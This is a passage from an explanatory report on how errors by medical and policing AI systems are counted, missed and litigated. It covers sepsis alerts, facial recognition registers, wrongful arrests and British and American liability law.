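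At the threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 18% of admissions but only 33% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight of them to find one case. Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model to their own patients before using it. In 2022 the company released a new version and, according to the health news site STAT, recommended that hospitals train it on their own data first.

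Anyone who followed up the alerts would eventually have noticed the low PPV. The 1,709 missed patients would not have become obvious in the same way, because a doctor who diagnoses sepsis without an alert has no particular reason to report a software error. Wong and colleagues found these patients by checking the records of every admission for sepsis, whether or not the software had flagged it.

### Changes after installation

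Drift is a change in a deployed model's performance over time as its inputs or surroundings change. For example, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the same Michigan hospital switched off the Epic model in April 2020, when COVID-19 changed the mix of patients and the model began to give too many false alerts.

A change in the images a model receives can be harder for staff to notice than a flood of alerts. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore et al., 2024) examined chest X-rays from before and during the arrival of COVID-19. Methods that compared the images detected the change, while the classifier's overall performance barely moved. The researchers concluded that performance alone is a poor guide to whether the data have changed. A hospital that monitored only average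 performance could have missed a problem in a small group of patients with a new disease, though monitoring only the images might have raised an alarm about a model that was still working.

### What recalls count

Recalls provide a national count of known faults. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee and colleagues examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them (6%) accounted for 182 recalls. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement (109 recalls), followed by delays or failures in how the device functioned. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

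The 6% recall figure does not measure how often a device gives a patient a wrong result, because a recall can mean correcting software rather than removing a product, and one fault can affect one hospital or a thousand. The share of devices with serious faults could also be higher than 6%, because a company recalls a product only after someone has noticed a problem and traced it to the device. If a program misses 15% of tumours instead of the expected 10%, a single hospital may never have enough missed cases to notice the difference.

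### The police counts

Police forces also publish counts from live facial recognition (LFR), often with a row for each deployment. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 10 false alerts from more than 3 million faces between September 2024 and September 2025. Officers arrested none of the ten people. They did not stop four of them and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

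The Metropolitan Police's more recent record, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), covers deployments from 6 January to 16 October but gives no totals. Its rows add up to 17 confirmed false alerts, about 2,880 alerts and about 4.6 million faces. The rows in Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) add up to 2 confirmed false alerts in ten months. Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) reports the final results of a trial that ended on 31 October 2026 after 100 deployments. The table also includes British Transport Police, whose six months at London railway stations produced one alert, which was wrong, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

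| Force and period | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | Share of faces | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan, year to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| Metropolitan, January to October 2026 | 4.6 million | 2,880 | 17 | 0.0004% | 0.6% |
| Greater Manchester, October 2025 to August 2026 | 988,000 | 416 | 2 | 0.0002% | 0.5% |
| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.0007% | 3.1% |
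| British Transport, February to July 2026 | Over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | Under 0.0002% | 100% |

Western Australia Police Force gives its 9 incorrect alerts as 0.00065%, a share of faces, and says that this reflects "a high level of system accuracy". The same nine errors are 3.1% of alerts, a percentage almost 5,000 times as large. Both figures are correct, but an officer looking at an alert needs the share of alerts, while a person deciding whether to walk past the van might want the share of faces.

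The British Transport Police's only alert was false, yet its rate of false alerts per face scanned is as low as any in the table. This rate can be low simply because a system issues few alerts, so it reveals little about whether those alerts are correct. The deployments cost more than £320,000 and took nearly 100 hours of police time, and no arrest came directly from an alert.

False alerts made up about five times as large a share of all alerts in Western Australia as they did for the Metropolitan Police in 2026, but the Australian software gave slightly less than twice as many false alerts per face scanned. The rest of the difference arises because the London cameras gave about three times as many alerts per face. Alert rates also varied between crowds within the Australian trial. At the Perth Royal Show, the cameras scanned 223,749 people and gave 15 alerts, less than a third of the rate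 per face at the trial's other locations.

The size of the watchlist also affects the number of false alerts per face scanned. The Metropolitan Police's watchlists usually held 17,000 to 18,500 faces in 2026, while Greater Manchester's held around 3,000 at first and mostly 9,000 to 10,000 later. Both forces had nearly the same rate per comparison between a scanned face and a watchlist face, with one false alert for every 4 to 5 billion comparisons. Greater Manchester's two errors are too few to establish its rate precisely, but its lower rate per face scanned is not evidence of better software or more careful officers.

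### Mistakes in the records

These registers contain clerical errors. On 1 October 2026, the Metropolitan Police recorded one false alert among 12,308 faces in Uxbridge as a rate of 0.00008%. The correct figure is 0.008%, a hundred times higher. Its entry for Bromley two days earlier lists seven alerts but counts none as true or false.

Greater Manchester's totals also differ between documents. Greater Manchester Police's *Freedom of Information Request Reference No* (2026), a reply dated 13 May, gives 1 false alert in 641,533 faces, but the register lists one in November 2025 and another at the Manchester Marathon in April 2026. Leaving out the November alert halves the published error rate. In August the force still acknowledged only the false alert for the woman at the marathon, according to Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition* (2026).

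The alerts that police count as true are a larger source of uncertainty. The Metropolitan Police's 2026 record lists about 50 "true alerts unconfirmed", three times the number of confirmed false alerts. These may be people whom officers thought the software had recognised correctly but did not manage to stop. If all of them were misidentified, the share of false alerts would rise from 0.6% to 2.3%. Most alerts would still be correct, so the force's main claim does not depend on how it classifies these cases.

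### Who the false alerts fall on

Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false facial recognition alerts in the year to September 2025 involved Black people, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force said the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant.

Whether that is right depends on what the force compares the eight with. If false alerts fell on passers-by at random and half of the people passing the cameras were Black, eight or more of the ten errors would involve Black people about 5% of the time. If 40% were Black, this would happen about 1% of the time. About 13.5% of London's population is Black. The proportion is higher in some of the places where police park the vans, but it would have to be close to half across all the sites for chance to be a plausible explanation.

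The imbalance could arise because the algorithm is worse at telling Black people apart or because the watchlist has many Black people on it. To separate these explanations, the force would have to publish the ethnic make-up of the watchlist and estimate that of the crowd.

### From alerts to arrests

A correct alert doesn't always lead to an arrest, and it may identify someone police don't want to arrest. In Western Australia, officers made 122 arrests and spoke to 146 registered sex offenders whom the cameras had identified. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) reports 962 arrests from 2,077 alerts in London. Those arrested included 549 people wanted by the courts and 85 who had broken conditions such as those imposed on sex offenders.

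Biometric Update reports that the British government keeps no central record of arrests or convictions resulting from LFR. The Home Office says crime fell significantly around Croydon when the Metropolitan Police put fixed cameras there, but crime may have fallen for other reasons. Figures from similar town centres without cameras would make the comparison more useful.

### People the cameras did not recognise

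According to POST, people judge the accuracy of facial recognition mainly by its false positives. Police can detect these errors by asking the person who they are. The Metropolitan Police's record has no column for people on the watchlist who passed unrecognised, because police have no way to count them.

The force's roughly 2,860 true alerts in 2026 are consistent with very different levels of performance. If the cameras recognised 89% of listed people, as in the National Physical Laboratory's test of the same algorithm, listed people walked past about 3,200 times and the cameras missed them about 350 times. If the cameras recognised only half, listed people walked past about 5,700 times and the cameras missed them about 2,860 times. The published record would look the same in both cases. Raising the threshold would make the record look better, because there would be fewer false alerts and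 the additional misses would not appear in it.

Police also can't check afterwards whether the system missed anyone on the watchlist. When there is no match, Western Australia Police Force deletes the data immediately and pixelates the person's face on the operator's screen. This protects the privacy of more than a million people who were not on the list, but it also removes the only evidence of those who were on it and went unrecognised. Keeping every face for later review would make the miss rate easier to study, but it would also make the system much more intrusive. Tests with volunteers can be used to study the miss rate without that intrusion.

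Similarly, missed diagnoses stay hidden because nobody rechecks a scan after a negative result. But the hospital still has the scan and the patient's name, so it can look for later diagnoses in a cancer registry. It could also ask experts to reread a sample of negative scans, though this is inefficient when the disease is rare. In the screening example from the beginning, the classifier left 9,449 women unflagged, 6 of whom had cancer. A random sample of 1,000 of those scans would contain fewer than one missed cancer on average, and the experts might miss it too.

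### Crowd density in Seoul and at the Kumbh Mela

In October 2022, 159 people died in a crush in a narrow alley in Itaewon, a nightlife district of Seoul. The city then began installing cameras with software that estimates the number of people per square metre, and planned to have 909 of them in 71 crowded areas by the end of 2023. When density becomes dangerous, the system alerts district and city officials, the police and the fire service.

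The software deals with only part of what went wrong in Itaewon. People in the street called the police about the crowding hours before the crush, and the police did not send enough officers to control it. An automatic warning might have been harder to ignore than a phone call, but it would have saved lives only if someone had closed the alley or moved people out.

India used similar software at the 2025 Kumbh Mela, a Hindu festival in Prayagraj that drew hundreds of millions of visits over six weeks. Organisers installed about 2,700 cameras, more than 300 of them with AI, and said beforehand that the system would warn them when crowds became too dense. In the early hours of 29 January, people broke through barriers near the river and trampled others resting on the ground. Officials reported 30 deaths, but a BBC investigation later counted at least 82.

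The disaster shows that the cameras were not enough to keep people safe, but it does not prove that the software failed to detect the crowd. The software may have underestimated the density, warned too late for anyone to act, or warned in time but police could not act because people had nowhere to go. A timestamped log of the estimates, the warnings and the orders that followed would help investigators tell which of these happened.

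Even with such a log, false alarms would be difficult to count. If the software warns that a platform is becoming dangerous, staff stop people entering, and nobody is hurt, the outcome does not show whether the warning prevented a crush or was unnecessary. Operators could at least check the density estimate by counting heads in the recorded video. This would show whether the software had measured the crowd correctly, but not whether anyone would have died if staff had let people in.

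## Individual cases of harm

Published error counts rarely show how a wrong result got past the people who should have caught it. Finding out requires tracing a single error from the image to the arrest or operation. Police errors are better documented than medical ones because an arrest involves a warrant, a charge and sometimes a lawsuit.

### Six months in jail over a fraud in Maryland

In December 2019 someone impersonated a customer at a bank in Montgomery County, Maryland, and withdrew cash from the customer's account. The bank's investigator took stills from the security cameras. According to *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest*, a summary by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), he sent a picture to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through face recognition software and replied with the name Kimberlee Williams. Police later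 arrested Williams, whom the ACLU represents.

ACLU (2026), a letter to the county's police chief, traces what happened next from the bank's and the detectives' documents. The bank investigator did not tell police who had run the search, which still they had used or how many other candidates the software had returned. In April 2020 one detective wrote that he was unsure how the bank had identified Williams and wanted "a separate verification", but her lawyers found no sign that anyone carried one out. A second detective compared the stills with photographs from an earlier arrest of Williams in Oklahoma, for writing bad cheques, and decided that she was the suspect. In his application for charges he wrote that the bank investigator had "developed" her as the suspect, and did not mention the software.

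Williams lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. The detectives had his criminal record, which listed a job in Oklahoma and no contact with Maryland. In a related fraud, someone had made out a cheque to a name unconnected with the accounts, and the ACLU found no record of any detective looking into it.

In June 2021 guards at a military base in Oklahoma found the warrant during a routine identity check and detained her. She spent 23 days in jail there and three months in Montgomery County, where prosecutors dropped the case after her lawyer had lined up alibi witnesses. Two other Maryland counties had charged her on the basis of the same identification, and she spent another two months in jail before they dropped their cases. All three police forces that identified her as the culprit had started from one search by an unknown person.

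The separate verification the first detective wanted should have stopped the error. The court was a later safeguard, but it could hardly question a face search nobody had told it about.

A written rule against relying on a face match alone may not be enough to prevent harm. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* describes the case of Angela Lipps, who says she spent six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota, about 1,200 miles from her home. The Fargo police had relied on software licensed to a neighbouring force. According to her lawsuit, that force and the state already had such a rule.

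### Three arrests in Jacksonville

Police in Jacksonville, Florida, can search about 15 million police photographs and 25 million driving-licence photographs. Under the database's terms of use, a result is a lead and not sufficient grounds for arrest, according to The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026). That investigation concerns a supermarket manager it calls Nick. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) covers Robert Dillon, whom police accused of trying to lure a child out of a restaurant. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) covers Jalil Richardson, whom police accused of selling a stolen car.

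| | Dillon | Richardson | Nick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Phone pictures of a security screen, with the face partly in shadow | Car park video | Two photographs sent to an undercover officer |
| Software's result | 93% match, wrong man | 85% match, wrong man | Right man |
| Human check | A restaurant employee picked him from a line-up | The buyer and his brother picked him from line-ups | Officers confirmed that he was the man in the photographs |
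| Evidence that police could have sought | Order and payment records | Work timesheets | Records of the online account |
| Time in jail | One night | 86 days | One night |

In Dillon's case, the police had evidence against the match before they applied for a warrant. The restaurant's manager had called the suspect a regular customer, but Dillon lived 300 miles away. A search of number-plate cameras had found none of his vehicles in the town around the time of the crime. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) alleges that the police told the court none of this. Dillon had denied involvement in December 2023, according to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, and police arrested him the following August, so they had eight months to find out where he had been. His lawsuit continues, and the sheriff's office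 has declined to comment.

Richardson's arrest is easier to defend. *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice* reports that the deputy also searched with a picture from a fake identity card. The sheriff's office told Action News Jax that both witnesses had spent about 30 minutes with the seller and had picked Richardson separately. The office said it was incorrect to assume that the software had been the deciding factor. A judge found that there was enough evidence for an arrest.

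The two eyewitness identifications were weaker evidence than they would normally be, because the software had chosen the man for his resemblance to the culprit. As the ACLU points out in Dillon's lawsuit, police choose the other faces in a line-up for their resemblance to the candidate, so an innocent candidate may well look more like the culprit than the others do. Suppose the software's candidate has a 1 in 10 chance of being guilty, and witnesses pick a guilty man 80% of the time. If they picked an innocent candidate one time in six, as they would by choosing at random among six photographs, two independent picks would raise the chance of guilt to 72%. If he resembled the culprit so closely that they picked him 60% of the time, two independent picks would raise it only to about 16%.

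A call to Richardson's employer would have provided much better evidence, because it wouldn't have depended on his face. Prosecutors dropped the case when his lawyer produced timesheets showing he had been at work in North Carolina. By then, Richardson says, he had lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

Deputies wrongly arrested Nick even though the software made no mistake. A man on a dating app had sent sexual messages and photographs of Nick to an undercover officer he believed was a 13-year-old girl. The software correctly identified Nick in the photographs, but the deputies assumed that he had also written the messages and arrested him six days after the conversation ended. The Florida Trib found no evidence that they had first asked for the account's records, which it says would have led them to a man with an earlier conviction for the same offence. The photographs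 also didn't match the account's profile picture. Before prosecutors dropped the charges, a court had ordered Nick to live apart from his children, and the family had lost $45,000 in wages and legal fees.

### Alvi Choudhury

In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a burglary about 100 miles away. They held him for 10 hours. Thames Valley Police had run a security camera image of the burglar through facial recognition software, which returned Choudhury's photograph. Biometric Update's *London testing facial recognition app for police as another false match surfaces* reports that officers compared the two faces and decided they matched. Choudhury says the burglar looked about ten years younger and had different features.

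The force apologised for Choudhury's distress but denies that the arrest was unlawful, saying that officers relied on their own visual assessment and not on the software. But they were comparing the burglar with a man the software had already picked out because he looked similar. Even passport staff did no better than untrained people at a similar task. If the age difference was as obvious as Choudhury says, the comparison should have prevented the error. Before taking him away, officers could also have asked where he had been. Biometric Update mentions no other evidence against him.

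Choudhury, who is of South Asian descent, says police admitted that bias in the software may have caused the arrest. That is plausible, because in the National Physical Laboratory's test of the same company's algorithm, Asian subjects triggered false matches far more often than White subjects at some thresholds. But a difference between groups can't show why the software returned Choudhury in particular. To find out, someone would have to repeat the search and examine his score and the other candidates. Choudhury says an officer told him that the force would not raise his case as part of its "wider organisational learning".

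### A bag of crisps in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old was sitting outside his high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had just eaten a bag of crisps. Omnilert software, which checks the school's security video for guns, raised an alert. Armed police arrived, made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him. They found no weapon and showed him the picture that had caused the alert.

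Unlike the officers who compared Choudhury's face with the burglar's, the school district's safety staff judged the image correctly and cancelled the alert. The principal did not realise this and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. Because the failure was in passing on the cancellation, better training in recognising guns would not have helped the student, but a rule against calling the police until the reviewer confirms the alert might have.

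Omnilert expressed regret but said its system had worked as intended, by raising an alert for people to verify. This is a reasonable description of the software, but a less convincing one of the whole system, which sent armed officers to a boy after a reviewer had found no gun. However, requiring a reviewer to confirm the alert before officers are sent could delay the response to a real gunman.

### Injuries reported to the FDA

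The closest medical equivalent to a police file is a report to the FDA that a device malfunctioned or hurt someone. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a 2026 investigation, found at least 1,401 such reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the agency's list of AI devices. Only 115, or 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The FDA warns that reports often lack detail, that several may describe the same incident, and that they cannot establish blame on their own.

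The most serious reports concern TruDi, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. TruDi had been on sale for about three years when its seller, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that the device now included machine learning. Until then, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, and by November 2025 these described injuries to at least 10 people. Two patients who had strokes are suing. One of them, Erin Ralph, alleges that the system misdirected her surgeon, who injured an artery that supplies the brain.

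Integra LifeSciences, which now owns Acclarent, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that there is no credible evidence of a causal connection. Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits and says it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it. The reports arrived about nine times as fast after the change, but this doesn't show that AI was responsible, because Reuters gives no figures for how many operations used the device in either period. Acclarent described the machine learning as identifying anatomy and planning a path between two points. If the device misreported the position of an instrument, the fault could lie in tracking technology it had before the change. Comparing a log of the positions it displayed with scans of the injury might show whether it misreported them.

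The reports of diagnostic errors are less dramatic. One alleged that Sonio Detect, a prenatal ultrasound program, was mislabelling parts of the fetus, but did not mention harm to any patient. Samsung Medison, which owns the program, said that the report did not indicate a safety issue and that the FDA had not asked for any action.

At least 16 other reports alleged that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and confirmed that the device had missed one abnormal rhythm. It said this error did not harm the patient, and nobody has shown otherwise. It blamed some of the other incidents on the way the data appeared on screen or on user confusion, but declined to explain every incident fully.

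### Why patients rarely become named cases

Richardson knew that he hadn't sold the car, but a woman whose mammogram comes back clear can't tell whether the result is wrong. Even if doctors find a tumour a year later, she may never learn that software analysed the scan or what score it gave. The tumour might have been too small to see, the image might have been poor, or the radiologist might have missed it independently of the software.

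Even the full record may not show whether software caused a wrong diagnosis. In the trial of lung pathology software, most of the wrong diagnoses that pathologists shared with the software were in cases they had also misdiagnosed without it. The researchers could identify the few errors that the software might have caused only because they also had the pathologists' unassisted diagnoses. A hospital would normally have only the final diagnosis, so it could not tell the two kinds of error apart.

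False alarms are hard to turn into cases for a different reason. A woman who has a biopsy because of a false alarm usually learns that she doesn't have cancer. She may be relieved, and she has little reason to ask whether a person or a program first suspected it.

### Fifteen known arrests

By June 2026, the ACLU knew of 15 people whom American police had wrongfully arrested since 2019 after incorrect face matches. Williams spent the second half of 2021 in jail, but the ACLU did not describe her as the fourteenth such person until April 2026. Lauren Yu, one of her lawyers, told the ACLU of Maryland that there was "no telling how many more" there had been.

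The total leaves out anyone who never learned that police had used a face search. Williams might not have found out if she had seen only the application for charges. The total would also leave out an innocent person who pleaded guilty to get out of jail. Nick doesn't fit the definition because his match was correct, and the local prosecutors who told Action News Jax about two wrong suspects named only Dillon and Richardson. The count also excludes cases abroad, such as Choudhury's, and stops that don't lead to an arrest, such as Shaun Thompson's in London.

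Police can also keep an error out of the record. In Reno, Nevada, officers arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's facial recognition software matched him with a man the casino had banned. A detective later watched video of the banned man and saw that he was not Killinger. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports, citing court records, that she had orders not to write up her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful. That conclusion became public because Killinger sued.

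The people in these cases also had unusually strong evidence of their innocence. Dillon, Richardson, Williams and Lipps all lived hundreds of miles from the crime, and the two men had been at work. Someone who lived two streets away and had spent the evening alone could not have cleared himself so easily. The known cases may therefore have been easier to correct than a typical case.

These cases show how a wrong match can survive several checks. Detectives and witnesses compared faces that the software had already found to be alike. In most of these cases, police apparently sought no evidence that didn't depend on the face before making the arrest. They arrested Dillon even though the number-plate search had found no trace of his vehicles. The cases can't show how often this happens, because nobody publishes how many wrong candidates American detectives receive and reject. Fifteen wrongful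 arrests since 2019 would mean that the checks failed half the time if detectives had received 30 wrong candidates, but only once in 20,000 times if they had received 300,000.

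## Who answers for an error in law

The Metropolitan Police paid Shaun Thompson a settlement after its cameras misidentified him as his brother in 2024, but no court has decided whether the officers who stopped him acted unlawfully. Answering for a decision, being blamed for it and paying for it are separate, and one can happen without the others. Answering for a decision means explaining and justifying it to someone entitled to ask. Blaming a person means judging that she did wrong, and paying means compensating the person harmed. If a radiologist in a British public hospital carelessly misses a tumour, her professional regulator can make her answer for it, but the hospital trust pays the damages, because English law makes employers liable for their staff's negligence.

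### Many people behind one error

One of the false alerts that preceded the Essex pause scored 55.19, just above the threshold of 55. Corsight trained the network, the force bought the software and chose the threshold, a senior officer authorised the deployment, and staff had to decide how to respond to the alert. A threshold of 56 would have prevented the alert, and a better network might have too.

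In a hospital, the developer, the managers who buy the software, the radiologist and her head of department have similar roles. The radiologist usually makes the final decision, but her ability to correct the software depends on the others. If her head of department allows her 20 seconds per scan, she will catch few of the software's mistakes.

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. People are normally responsible for an outcome only if they could have foreseen and controlled it. The developer of a learning machine doesn't write the rules it learns, and the user can't predict each output. Matthias concluded that it may be unfair to hold the developer or the user responsible, and that the machine can't be responsible either.

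The premise about foresight is weak for the classifiers in hospitals and police vans. A hospital that uses the screening classifier can't know which women's cancers it will miss, but can expect it to miss about 6 of every 60. The hospital accepted that risk when it chose the threshold. Daniel Tigard adds in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that holding someone responsible can mean several things, including demanding an explanation, and that people can still do these things when a machine is involved. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci replied in the same year that there are several gaps, which need different remedies. For example, a police force may know that it has to pay for a wrongful arrest but be unable to explain why its software matched the two faces.

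Madeleine Elish worries about the opposite, that people will too easily find someone to blame. She calls the human operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash, because the operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The radiologist with 20 seconds per scan is in this position.

If the hospital chose a sensible threshold and its staff were careful, a missed cancer may be nobody's fault. That is a problem for the patient mainly because negligence law makes compensation depend on fault.

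### Doctors who follow or reject the software

A patient who sues for negligence must prove that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor and that this caused the harm. English courts have held since 1957 that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way, provided that their view is logically defensible. The test applies to the doctor's conduct, so she is not negligent merely because she disagreed with software that turned out to be right. She might be negligent if she dismissed the software's alert without looking at the scan again, or accepted a result that any competent colleague would have found implausible.

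In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen pointed out that similar American rules encourage doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. Doctors who follow standard care have a defence even if they ignored good advice from the software, but they can be liable if they depart from standard care on its advice and harm a patient. This could change if using the software becomes part of standard care.

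Proving that the mistake caused the harm can be harder than proving the mistake. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly told a man that a lump was harmless, which delayed his cancer treatment by about nine months. His estimated chance of a cure fell from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected his claim by three votes to two, because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment. A patient whose chance fell from 60% to 40% could have won. The same rule would apply if software had contributed to the delay.

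### How mock jurors judged radiologists

In 2025, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The participants read different versions of what the software had found. The table shows roughly what share of them sided with the patient:

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
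| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, with a figure for how often its alerts are wrong | 49% | 73% |

Disagreeing with the software counted heavily against the radiologist, and agreeing with it did not clearly protect her. Telling participants how often alerts are wrong removed the effect of disagreeing in the brain bleed case. The effect fell less in the lung cancer case, and that drop could be due to chance. In a follow-up by Bernstein's group, about 75% of participants sided with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI result, compared with about 53% if she had read it both before and after seeing the result.

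Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested a treatment decision instead of a diagnosis. Potential jurors found a doctor more reasonable for accepting the software's advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the software advised unusual care, they did not find a doctor more reasonable for rejecting the advice than for accepting it.

Participants in these experiments read a short description and decided without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors. The results also have little bearing on England, where a judge almost always decides clinical negligence claims without a jury. But American radiologists may act on what they expect a jury to think. If they recalled every flagged woman in the screening example to avoid a lawsuit, about nine in ten of those women would be healthy.

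### Claims against the maker

A patient can also sue the company that made the software. In the United States, her chances depend partly on how the device reached the market. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal law blocks most state-law claims about the safety of devices that went through pre-market approval. *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) left such claims largely open for devices cleared through the 510(k) process. Almost all AI devices were cleared that way, so few of their makers can use the *Riegel* defence. The patient still has to show what was wrong with the product, which is difficult if nobody can tell from a network's weights why it produced a particular result.

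The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The maker also remains liable for defects that come from updates under its control, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

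The rules on proof may matter more to patients. Once a claimant shows that her case is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court must presume the product was defective. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the damage, the claimant may need to show only that the defect or link is likely. The court then presumes that it exists, and the maker can try to prove otherwise.

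But a missed tumour doesn't prove that the software was defective. Software that achieves the 90% sensitivity its maker promised will still miss one cancer in ten. The claimant would have a stronger case if disclosure showed that the software caught only 70% of cancers on images from her hospital's scanner and the maker had given no warning. The hospital could also become liable, because anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control counts as its manufacturer. Retraining a model on the hospital's own patients, as Epic recommended for its sepsis model, might count as such a modification.

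The directive offers little help to someone the police wrongly stop. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not the loss of liberty itself.

### The Bridges judgment

British police have used live facial recognition (LFR) without a statute written for it, relying on their general powers and their own policies. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged this in Wales, believing that South Wales Police's cameras had captured his face at least twice, once at a protest against the arms trade. Bridges lost at first but won on three grounds at the Court of Appeal in 2020 (Ball, 2026, *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute*).

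The court found that the force's rules did not make clear who could be on a watchlist or where officers could use the cameras. The rules left so much to individual officers that the interference with privacy was not "in accordance with the law", as Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires. The court also found the force's data protection assessment deficient for related reasons, and held that the force had breached its equality duty by not doing enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

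The court held that the force had to check the software for bias, though it did not find that the software was biased. The judges understood why the vendor had kept details of its training data secret, but this did not excuse the force. A police force therefore has to answer for software it buys even if the developer won't explain it. The court also accepted that a police policy could in principle be a sufficient legal basis, which gave forces a reason to write better policies instead of waiting for Parliament.

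### Shaun Thompson's stop

On 23 February 2024, Thompson, who volunteers with a group that tries to keep young people out of gangs, walked past cameras near London Bridge. The software matched him with his brother, who was wanted by a court for breaking bail after being accused of seriously assaulting Thompson. According to the High Court judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the watchlist, but they questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints.

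According to the judges, the officers let Thompson go after checking police records on his brother, and a picture of his passport on his phone confirmed who he was. Thompson says in Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case* that his bank cards and passport didn't convince them. The stop lasted over 20 minutes, according to Big Brother Watch's *facial recognition fight support the appeal*.

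Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, sued in May 2024. The force reviewed its policy and published a new one that September. Thompson and Carlo then dropped their challenge to the old policy, in an agreement that included Thompson's settlement, and challenged the new one. The court therefore ruled on a policy introduced after officers stopped Thompson.

### What the High Court decided

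The claimants argued that the new policy did not limit officers' discretion clearly enough to count as law. They accepted that police have the power to use live facial recognition (LFR), and did not argue that the policy was disproportionate. The court dismissed their claim on 21 April 2026, and Holgate and Farbey called the policy's limits "a long way from Bridges". The policy allows LFR only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect major events and infrastructure, or where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. It also sets out who can be on each watchlist and requires a senior officer to authorise each deployment.

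The claimants' best point was about where the force could put cameras. The force divides London into hexagons with sides of 200 metres, and a hexagon can count as a crime hotspot if it is in the top quarter of its police district for crime or for the rise in crime. Officers can also put cameras on access routes within about 300 metres of a hotspot. A hexagon covers about 0.1 square kilometres, or about 0.75 with everything within 300 metres of it included. If the hotspots were well spread out, a quarter of the hexagons and the zones around them could cover most of London.

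The judges refused to admit expert evidence on how much of the city the policy covered. They thought a power could be broad without being arbitrary, and the test was whether rules governed its use or officers could act on a whim. The High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026) adds that some quiet places qualify as hotspots while many busy ones do not.

One step in the reasoning conflicts with the judgment's own figures. Holgate and Farbey wrote that a watchlist could include people with no connection to the place, with "no more or less intrusion on the human rights of innocent people". The cameras do scan every passer-by either way, but the judges had quoted National Physical Laboratory estimates in which a list ten times as long gives ten times as many false matches, so with extra names police wrongly stop more people. The mistake may not have changed the result, since the sentence concerned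 whether the policy was predictable, not how much harm it did.

### What the court left open

The court did not decide how accurate LFR is. It recorded that 2.1% of the force's alerts from January to early September 2024 were false, and that there were no false alerts among the 453 in the rest of that year. Nobody challenged the laboratory's methods or conclusions, or referred the judges to the text of its report. The judges relied on a police witness's statement that the laboratory had found no statistically significant differences by race or gender.

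The court did not clear the policy of discrimination either. The claimants did not invoke the equality duty on which Bridges had won, and the judges said the claimants' lawyer had "no more than faintly asserted" the risk of racial discrimination. A future claimant with figures on who walks past the cameras, who is on the watchlists and who triggers false alerts could still bring a discrimination case.

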